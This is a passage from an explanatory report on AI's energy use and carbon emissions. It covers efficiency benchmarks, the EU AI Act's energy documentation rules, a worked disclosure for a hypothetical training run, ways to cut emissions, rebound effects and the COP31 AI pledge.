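Schwartz and colleagues' proposal has therefore prompted much research, but most papers still do not report efficiency alongside accuracy. One likely reason is that an author gains little by adding an energy figure that competing papers leave out.

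### Benchmarks and ratings

Benchmark organisers set the rules, so they don't have to persuade each author to report efficiency. MLPerf, a series of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a set quality, or how quickly it can run a trained one. Power measurements are optional, and most companies submit only speed, so a company whose system uses a lot of power can leave that result out. MLPerf compares computer systems, so it is more useful for choosing hardware than for choosing a model.

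AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY compare the energy use of models. AI Energy Score runs each model on the same type of GPU and gives it one to five stars based on how its energy use compares with that of other models doing the same task. The rating doesn't account for the quality of the answers, so a small model that answers badly can get five stars. ML.ENERGY reports energy use at different serving speeds, so developers can see how much more energy a faster response uses.

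*Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* proposes a label from A to E, like those on refrigerators. The most carbon-efficient 15% of workloads in a reference set get an A, the next 20% a B, the middle 30% a C, the next 20% a D and the last 15% an E. The grade depends on CO2e per operation for training, or per 1,000 tokens for inference.

The study's examples show the weakness of this choice. A university cluster that used 1,900 kWh a month moved its jobs to hours when the grid was cleaner. Its emissions fell from 665 to 450 kg and its grade rose from C to B, although it used the same amount of electricity. Dividing by operations causes a second problem, because a researcher who trains a model for twice as long as necessary keeps the same grade.

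| Scheme | What it compares | How it treats the quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf with power | Computer systems running the same model | The rules set a minimum |
| AI Energy Score | Models on the same type of GPU | Not part of the rating |
| ML.ENERGY | Models and ways of serving them | Lists speed, but the energy figure does not reflect accuracy |
| A–E label | Any workload, against a reference set | Not part of the rating |

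Only MLPerf includes quality in its comparison. Users of the other three have to find an accuracy score elsewhere and combine it with the efficiency results, as in the plot above.

### Software Carbon Intensity for AI

The Green Software Foundation developed an AI version of its general software standard, described in the first section, with experts from more than 20 member organisations. It ratified the AI version in late 2025 and planned to submit it to the International Organization for Standardization in the second quarter of 2026, according to the foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*. Like the general standard, the AI version divides the sum of operational and embodied emissions by a functional unit.

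A consumer score covers running the model and uses units such as one token, one image, one second of video or one completed workflow. A provider score covers everything from planning and data preparation to training and retirement, and the provider chooses whether to report it per operation, per training token or per parameter.

The provider's choice of unit greatly affects the score. The hypothetical training run emitted 493 tonnes, including hardware. The table compares its model with one that has twice the parameters but was trained on half as many tokens, so training takes the same number of operations and emits the same amount. Both scores leave out development work, which a full provider score would include.

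| Unit | 30 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens | 60 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Per parameter | 16 mg | 8 mg |
| Per training token | 0.06 mg | 0.12 mg |
| Per billion billion operations | 342 g | 342 g |

The larger model looks twice as good as the smaller one per parameter but twice as bad per token. None of the three units reflects how well the model works. A developer can still use a provider score to track its own training methods over time, but a customer choosing between two companies' models should ask for each model's total footprint and accuracy.

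*Beyond Watts*, a set of notes by the Green Software Foundation's executive director, suggests measuring energy, carbon or water per task completed to an agreed standard. The notes do not represent the Foundation's formal position. Suppose one coding agent uses 100 Wh per attempt and half of its attempts pass the tests, while another uses 150 Wh and 90% pass. If people repeat failed attempts, the first agent uses 200 Wh per finished task and the second about 167 Wh, so the second is more efficient despite using more energy per attempt. The result depends on who defines a pass, and an easier test would improve the score without saving any energy. Developers also calculate every version of the score themselves, and no one has to verify it.

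### The EU's duty to document energy use

The firmest legal rule on the subject is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that does not know the figure can base it on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

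The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to new models, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). Providers give the documentation to the authorities when asked but do not have to publish it.

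Article 53 exempts many open-source models from documenting their energy use, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations. The invented run took 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer would probably be exempt if it released the model under a free and open-source licence. At the same efficiency, a run would need about 8,300 MWh to reach the threshold.

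Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. In its transparency chapter, which an Italian legal website lists as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalita generali* (2025), signatories commit to keeping model documentation current and giving relevant information to companies that build on their models. The code's documentation form has fields for the energy used in training and, where applicable, in inference. But a provider can leave out the energy figure if it lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier. That could excuse many developers who rent their accelerators, even though a customer can usually read the GPUs' power and estimate the rest (see the section on measurement). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European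 Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that the exemption contradicts the Act. The objection looks sound because the Act already allows estimates.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 53. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Annex XI, and confirms that the duties on general-purpose models continue. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, new powers to demand information and to impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

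The Green Software Foundation criticises the Act for requiring reports of energy use but not carbon emissions. It gives the example of a 1,000 MWh training run, which emits about 20 tonnes in Sweden, 350 in Germany and 700 in Poland. The Foundation also acknowledges that kilowatt-hours are easier for a regulator to check and do not depend on a choice between average and marginal emission rates. As the first section explained, kilowatt-hours are enough for comparing models, but a regulator judging the climate effect of a particular run also needs to know where it took place.

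Providers also lack a common method. Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards on the energy and resource use of AI, and a progress report is due by August 2028. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation the Commission ran in spring 2026 on how to measure AI's energy use over its whole life, partly to design a possible energy and emissions label. According to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label, so a compulsory one would probably need new legislation.

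### A disclosure for the invented run

A developer can publish more than the law requires with little extra work. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* proposes reporting at least the hardware, the electricity used and how researchers measured it, the PUE, the grid's region and the time period, and the size of the job. The disclosure below adds accuracy and reports energy and carbon separately.

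| | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | | |
| Accuracy | 90% | The developer's main test |
| Accuracy of a smaller version | 80%, with 100 MWh | The same test and type of server |
| **Work** | | |
| Computing | 1,000 accelerators for 1,000 hours | Job records |
| Operations | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 30 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens |
| **Energy** | | |
| Servers | 1,000 MWh | Meters on the servers |
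| Whole data centre | 1,200 MWh | The site's PUE of 1.2 |
| Experiments and failed runs | Not logged; perhaps 610 to over 28,000 MWh | Ratios from four documented projects |
| **Carbon** | | |
| Electricity, location-based | 480 tonnes | Local grid's annual average of 400 g per kWh |
| Electricity, market-based | 0 tonnes | 1,200 solar certificates, which cover a third of the use hour by hour |
| Hardware manufacture | 13 tonnes | Public estimates for the servers and accelerators |

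The energy lines let a reader compare this model's electricity use with that of a model trained on a different grid, or recalculate the emissions with another intensity. If the developer had published only the 480 tonnes, a reader could not tell whether training used 1,200 MWh on this grid or 9,600 MWh on a grid at 50 g per kWh. The market-based figure of zero would be even less informative, because it could be reported for any amount of electricity. If the AI Act's documentation duty applied to this model, the developer would report the 1,200 MWh as training energy but would not have to publish any of the table.

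## Using the figures to cut emissions

Developers and data-centre operators can lower every term in the formula. Using smaller models, running fewer experiments, choosing more efficient chips and keeping them busier all reduce machine energy. A more efficient building lowers PUE, running jobs where or when electricity is cleaner lowers carbon intensity, and keeping hardware in service longer lowers the embodied share. Because the operational terms are multiplied together, moderate cuts in several of them can combine into a very large cut.

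### A 57-fold cut, step by step

Patterson and colleagues compared two ways of training a translation model to the same accuracy. The first, described in the first section, trained a Transformer on eight P100 GPUs in an average American data centre and emitted 0.1357 tonnes. The second trained the Evolved Transformer, which Google's architecture search had found, on eight TPUs in the company's Iowa data centre and emitted 0.0024 tonnes, 57 times less. The table shows the changes between them one at a time.

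| Change | Electricity (kWh) | Emissions at the local grid's intensity (kg) | Emissions after purchased clean power (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 316 | 135.7 | 135.7 |
| Move to Google's Iowa data centre | 221 | 105.5 | 17.7 |
| Use the Evolved Transformer | 185 | 88.3 | 14.8 |
| Use TPUs | 30 | 14.3 | 2.4 |

Electricity use fell 10.5-fold. The chips account for a factor of 6.2, the data centre for 1.4 and the model for 1.2. Calculated from the local grid's carbon intensity, emissions fell only 9.5-fold, to 0.0143 tonnes, because Iowa's grid was dirtier than the American average. The wind power that Google bought and matched to its use by the hour cut emissions by a further factor of six.

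Most developers could not repeat the gain from the chips, because NVIDIA designed the P100 for graphics and few people now train large models on such hardware.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to a newer model, Primer, on newer TPUs. Energy use fell 83-fold from the 2017 starting point and emissions fell 747-fold. The paper attributes the further ninefold cut in emissions to location. It calls these emissions "gross", but its carbon intensities follow Google's hourly method, which deducts purchased clean power. Its cleanest American site for 2020 is Iowa, where a developer without Google's wind contracts would keep the 83-fold energy saving but gain almost nothing from the location.

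### Smaller models and fewer experiments

Cutting the number of operations a model performs does not reduce its electricity use by the same proportion. The Evolved Transformer needs 1.6 times fewer operations than the original Transformer, but it used only 1.2 times less electricity on GPUs and 1.3 times less on TPUs.

Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, can save more. Google's GLaM has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses at most 8% of them for any token. It scored higher than GPT-3, and training it took about 460 MWh, 2.8 times less electricity. Some of that saving came from newer chips rather than sparsity. Patterson and colleagues report a 14-fold cut in emissions for GLaM, but this also includes a fivefold reduction for its Oklahoma site, again after counting purchased clean power.

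A provider can save energy by sending each question to the smallest model that can answer it. Llopis-Garcia estimates that a chat answer takes 0.03 Wh from a small model and 0.37 Wh from a frontier one. At those figures, if users notice every bad answer and ask the large model again, trying the small one first saves energy as long as it succeeds more than 8% of the time. In practice, users may not notice bad answers, which limits this approach.

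Experiments may offer the largest saving in training. At Olmo 3's ratio of experiments to final run, the invented run's experiments emit about 2,050 tonnes, so cutting them by a quarter would save more than the 480 tonnes the final run emits. Stopping failed runs sooner would help only a little, since they took 10% of GPU time at Kyutai. Testing ideas at a smaller scale helps more, and it cut the computing in Google's architecture search 18.7-fold.

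The number of times people must train a model before the search that produced it saves energy overall depends on the model's size. Patterson and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that more than a few times is enough. For the translation model, it would take about 750 runs on TPUs to offset the search, which used 7.5 MWh, because the new design saves about 10 kWh per run. Training the much larger chatbot Meena once saved more energy than the search used.

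### Better chips, busier chips and better buildings

Moving from the P100 to Google's second-generation TPU cut energy use by a factor of 5.7, and the fourth generation cut it by a further factor of 2.4. However, in the replacement example in the section on embodied emissions, the energy savings took about three years to offset the emissions from manufacturing the new hardware on a 400 g/kWh grid, and 25 years on a 50 g/kWh grid.

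Operators can cut emissions without new hardware by keeping their existing chips busy. In tests by Latif and colleagues, larger batches cut the energy used to train one image classifier to a quarter. For serving, the average set-up in Llopis-Garcia's data used two to three times as much GPU energy as the most efficient. However, users wait longer when more people share a chip, and very large batches can reduce a trained model's accuracy. A busy provider may also have little left to gain, as idle reserve machines made up only 0.02 of the 0.24 Wh in Google's Gemini measurement.

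More efficient buildings offer a smaller saving. Moving the hypothetical run from a site with a PUE of 1.36 to one with a PUE of 1.09 would cut its electricity use by 20%. A perfect building, with a PUE of 1.0, would cut the remaining use by only 8%.

### Moving work to a cleaner place or hour

Differences between grids are far larger. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) cites intensities of 7 g per kWh in Sweden, 43 g in France and 554 g in Poland. At those intensities, the invented run would emit 8, 52 or 665 tonnes. These are averages, and the actual saving from moving a run depends on which plants respond to the extra demand.

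It is unclear how much data centres could cut emissions by choosing better locations. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the largest American data centres' electricity demand is on grids dirtier than the national average, while the Harvard study estimates about a quarter. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the fuel mix in the same paper, which is 54% fossil, compared with about 60% nationally.

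*From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, describes how Google forecasts demand and grid intensity a day ahead and shifts flexible jobs between data centres. It also reports a simulation of three AI sites in which some jobs had to run without interruption. Coordinated scheduling cut emissions by 4.5% and costs by at least 1.69% compared with four other schemes. The emissions cut is far below the 30% that Dodge and colleagues found for very short jobs, and closer to the cut of less than 2% they found from delaying an eight-day run by up to a day.

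Idle chips are one reason the savings are small. Suppose the invented run operates only during the eight sunny hours of each day, when the grid emits 200 g per kWh, and pauses for the other sixteen, when it emits 500 g. Its computing would emit 240 tonnes instead of 480, but the job would take 3,000 hours, and the servers would be idle for 2,000 of them. At 23% of their training power, the idle servers would emit about 280 tonnes, which is more than the computing saved. The operator could run other jobs during the pauses, but those jobs would then use the higher-carbon electricity. Shifting work in time is most effective when an operator has spare machines that it can switch off.

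Moving work to cleaner hours also saves less when several data centres do it at once. If a grid would otherwise waste 100 MW of solar power at noon, the first data centre to move 100 MW of work there adds no emissions. A second that moves another 100 MW may be running on gas, at 450 g of CO2e per kWh.

Latency, the delay before a user gets a reply, rules out moving some work to distant data centres. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 km through fibre and back, which matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all for an answer that takes half a minute. Training can run anywhere with available chips, provided the data can be moved there. The invented run's 8 trillion tokens of text would fit on a few hard drives, but a large video collection would take longer to copy, and privacy law or a contract may require medical or financial records to stay in one country.

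### Keeping hardware longer

Extending the servers' life from four years to six would cut the invented run's share of hardware manufacturing emissions from 13 tonnes to about 9, a saving of less than 1% of the run's total emissions. On a grid that emits 50 g per kWh, the same change would save about 6%. The saving matters more to a company that is buying hardware quickly, because its accounts record the full manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase.

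### The predicted plateau

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total footprint of machine-learning training would level off and then shrink during the 2020s if everyone adopted efficient models, chips, buildings and locations. As evidence, they reported that machine learning made up 10–15% of Google's energy use in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, even though use of machine learning had grown. But a constant share of a growing total still means rising energy use, and Google's total rose from 15.4 TWh for the whole company in 2020 to 42 TWh for its data centres alone in 2025.

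No large company reports training emissions separately, so the prediction can be checked only indirectly. Google's 2025 results compare with its 2024 results as follows.

| Google's 2025 figure | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Electricity demand | up 37% |
| Operational emissions | down 2% |
| Supply-chain emissions | up 25% |
| Total emissions | up 16% or 18% |

Google published the first two figures, and the third comes from PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* puts the total increase at 18% and attributes it largely to computing hardware, steel and concrete. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, puts it at 16%. Trellis also puts Google's emissions more than 80% above their 2019 level. Holmberg reports that Amazon's emissions rose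 sharply too, and quotes Google's sustainability chief, Kate Brandt: "Our AI infrastructure buildout is currently accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing."

Clean-power contracts account for much of the 2% fall. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 15.1 million tonnes for purchased electricity in 2025 by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method. Because electricity demand rose 37%, the location-based figure almost certainly rose too.

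Individual runs have grown much faster. GPT-3's training emitted 552 tonnes in 2020, and estimates for Grok 4 in 2025 range from about 73,000 to 154,000. The prediction depended on everyone adopting the best practices, and a run powered by gas turbines in Memphis did not meet that condition. But Google did adopt them, and its electricity use still nearly tripled in five years.

### Totals and scenarios

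The IEA expects all data centres together to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, while use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% and should triple by 2030. The main scenarios in the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, changed little from the year before, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. In the United States, data centres could use 9–17% of all electricity by 2030, according to an industry projection quoted in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

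Xie and colleagues estimated emissions site by site. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centres, used public evidence such as power density and cooling to identify those built for AI, and matched each of these to its grid or its own generators. They then projected the sites' announced expansion under three paths for the grid, with the same electricity demand in each.

| Year and path | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Implied intensity (g per kWh) |
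|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57 | 20.4 | 357 |
| 2030, current policies | about 250 | 68.7 | 275 |
| 2030, countries meet their climate pledges | about 250 | 53.6 | 214 |
| 2030, on course for net zero in 2050 | about 250 | 48.3 | 193 |

If electricity use reached 250 TWh, keeping emissions at the 2024 level would require a carbon intensity of about 82 g per kWh. Under current policies, emissions fall in only 6 of the 80 countries and American states in the study. In Oregon, one of the six, AI's electricity use nearly doubles but emissions halve because the grid becomes much cleaner.

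Gas generators that operators plan to build at their Texas data centres would cancel much of the benefit of a cleaner grid. The state's AI data centres would emit 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid stayed as it is. A cleaner grid alone would cut that to 10 million, but the on-site generators would raise it to 16 million.

The projections cover emissions from running the sites but not from manufacturing the hardware or extracting the fuel. They depend on announced projects, some of which will never open, and on guesses about which sites count as AI. The published range of 61–74 million tonnes for current policies does not account for uncertainty about which sites count as AI or for differences between grid models.

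Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, makes a more pessimistic case. He reports that fossil plants rose from 26% to 51% of the potential generation waiting to connect to American grids between August 2024 and August 2026. Many queued projects are never built, so this is better evidence of developers' plans than of future emissions. He also estimates that the 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators Anthropic agreed to buy in November 2026 would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. This is plausible, since the IEA found that sites relying on their own gas need 30–70% more capacity than they use, which implies 5–6.5 million tonnes at the intensity of a simple turbine.

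Joshi's claim that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than international aviation is harder to support. International flights emit roughly half a billion tonnes a year, over 20 times Xie and colleagues' estimate for running AI data centres in 2024. For the claim to hold, manufacturing and construction would have to account for nearly all of the difference.

### The rebound effect

Efficiency makes a service cheaper or faster, so people use more of it. The rebound effect is the part of the expected saving that this extra use cancels:

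$$\text{rebound} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}$$

Suppose a service uses 100 MWh a month and a new model halves the energy per answer. The expected saving is 50 MWh. If the lower price leads people to ask 60% more questions, the service uses 80 MWh and saves only 20 MWh. The other 30 MWh of the expected saving is lost, which is a rebound of 60%. If people ask 150% more questions, the service uses 125 MWh, more than before the new model, and the rebound is 150%.

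The strongest evidence of rebound in AI comes from the IEA. Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have risen at least 15-fold, but the main providers' active users only tripled. Much of the growth in electricity use came from tasks such as video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. By comparison, replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses the same evidence to argue that workload and efficiency should be forecast separately.

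None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth. Rebound includes only the use that would not have happened without the improvement, and better models and heavy investment would have attracted users anyway. Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data-centre computing capacity grew by 550% while electricity use rose by 6%. These totals alone do not show whether efficiency offset growth that would have happened anyway or made that growth affordable.

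Rebound probably also depends on the kind of saving. At 10 cents per kWh, the invented run's electricity costs about 12 cents per accelerator-hour, or 6% of the $2 rental price assumed earlier. A more efficient building lowers that price by a percent or two and should attract few new users. Software that lets each chip process twice as many questions nearly halves the price per question, so its rebound could be large.

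### Replies to the rebound argument

Emissions will be harder to cut without efficiency, even if efficiency alone is not enough. In the net-zero scenario above, AI data centres still emit 2.4 times as much in 2030 as in 2024, so cleaner grids are not enough on their own either. But efficiency does not guarantee a cut. Where a shortage of grid connections limits growth, an operator that halves its energy per answer can serve twice as many answers on the same power, leaving its emissions unchanged. A cap on emissions or a clean-power requirement would change that, because efficiency would then determine how much computing fits under the limit.

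AI may also avoid emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as optimising industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. The saving would depend on energy companies overcoming shortages of skills and data. The IEA also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which would cancel between about a third and all of the saving. Many of the energy-saving uses may need far less computing than chatbots and video generators, so their savings don't justify every other use of AI.

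*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model that links the economy and the climate. Its result depends partly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. The researchers cite improvements of 20% a year for data centres but assume 7.83%, to allow for the energy used in manufacturing. Over ten years, energy per unit of computing would fall by 89% at the higher rate and by 56% at the lower one.

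### The COP31 pledge

In Antalya on 16 November 2026, the Turkish presidency of the COP31 climate talks and the UN's telecommunications agency launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, according to ITU (2026). Signatories promise to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, design and buy AI responsibly, support the assessment and reporting of its environmental impact, and help fund AI for climate action. The pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations.

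Governments can also choose from a list of further commitments, which include asking AI providers to disclose energy and environmental data, publishing a national inventory of computing's energy use and emissions, and gradually requiring AI infrastructure to run on low-emission power.

The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, including those of nine countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), while allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) gives 80 endorsements and 271 commitments. Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but cited its own new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Total emissions can still rise under such a target if electricity use grows fast enough.

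South Korea signed, and the other eight countries are small. The United States, China and South Korea used about 80% of the electricity in Xie and colleagues' 2024 inventory, but South Korea produced only about 4% of the emissions.

Before the pledge's launch, the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, published *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). The pledge remains open for signature until COP32 at the end of 2027, when signatories are due to begin annual reviews that run to 2030. Its main text sets no baseline or numerical target, so there will be little to measure in the reviews unless governments choose the disclosure and inventory commitments and collect the data.
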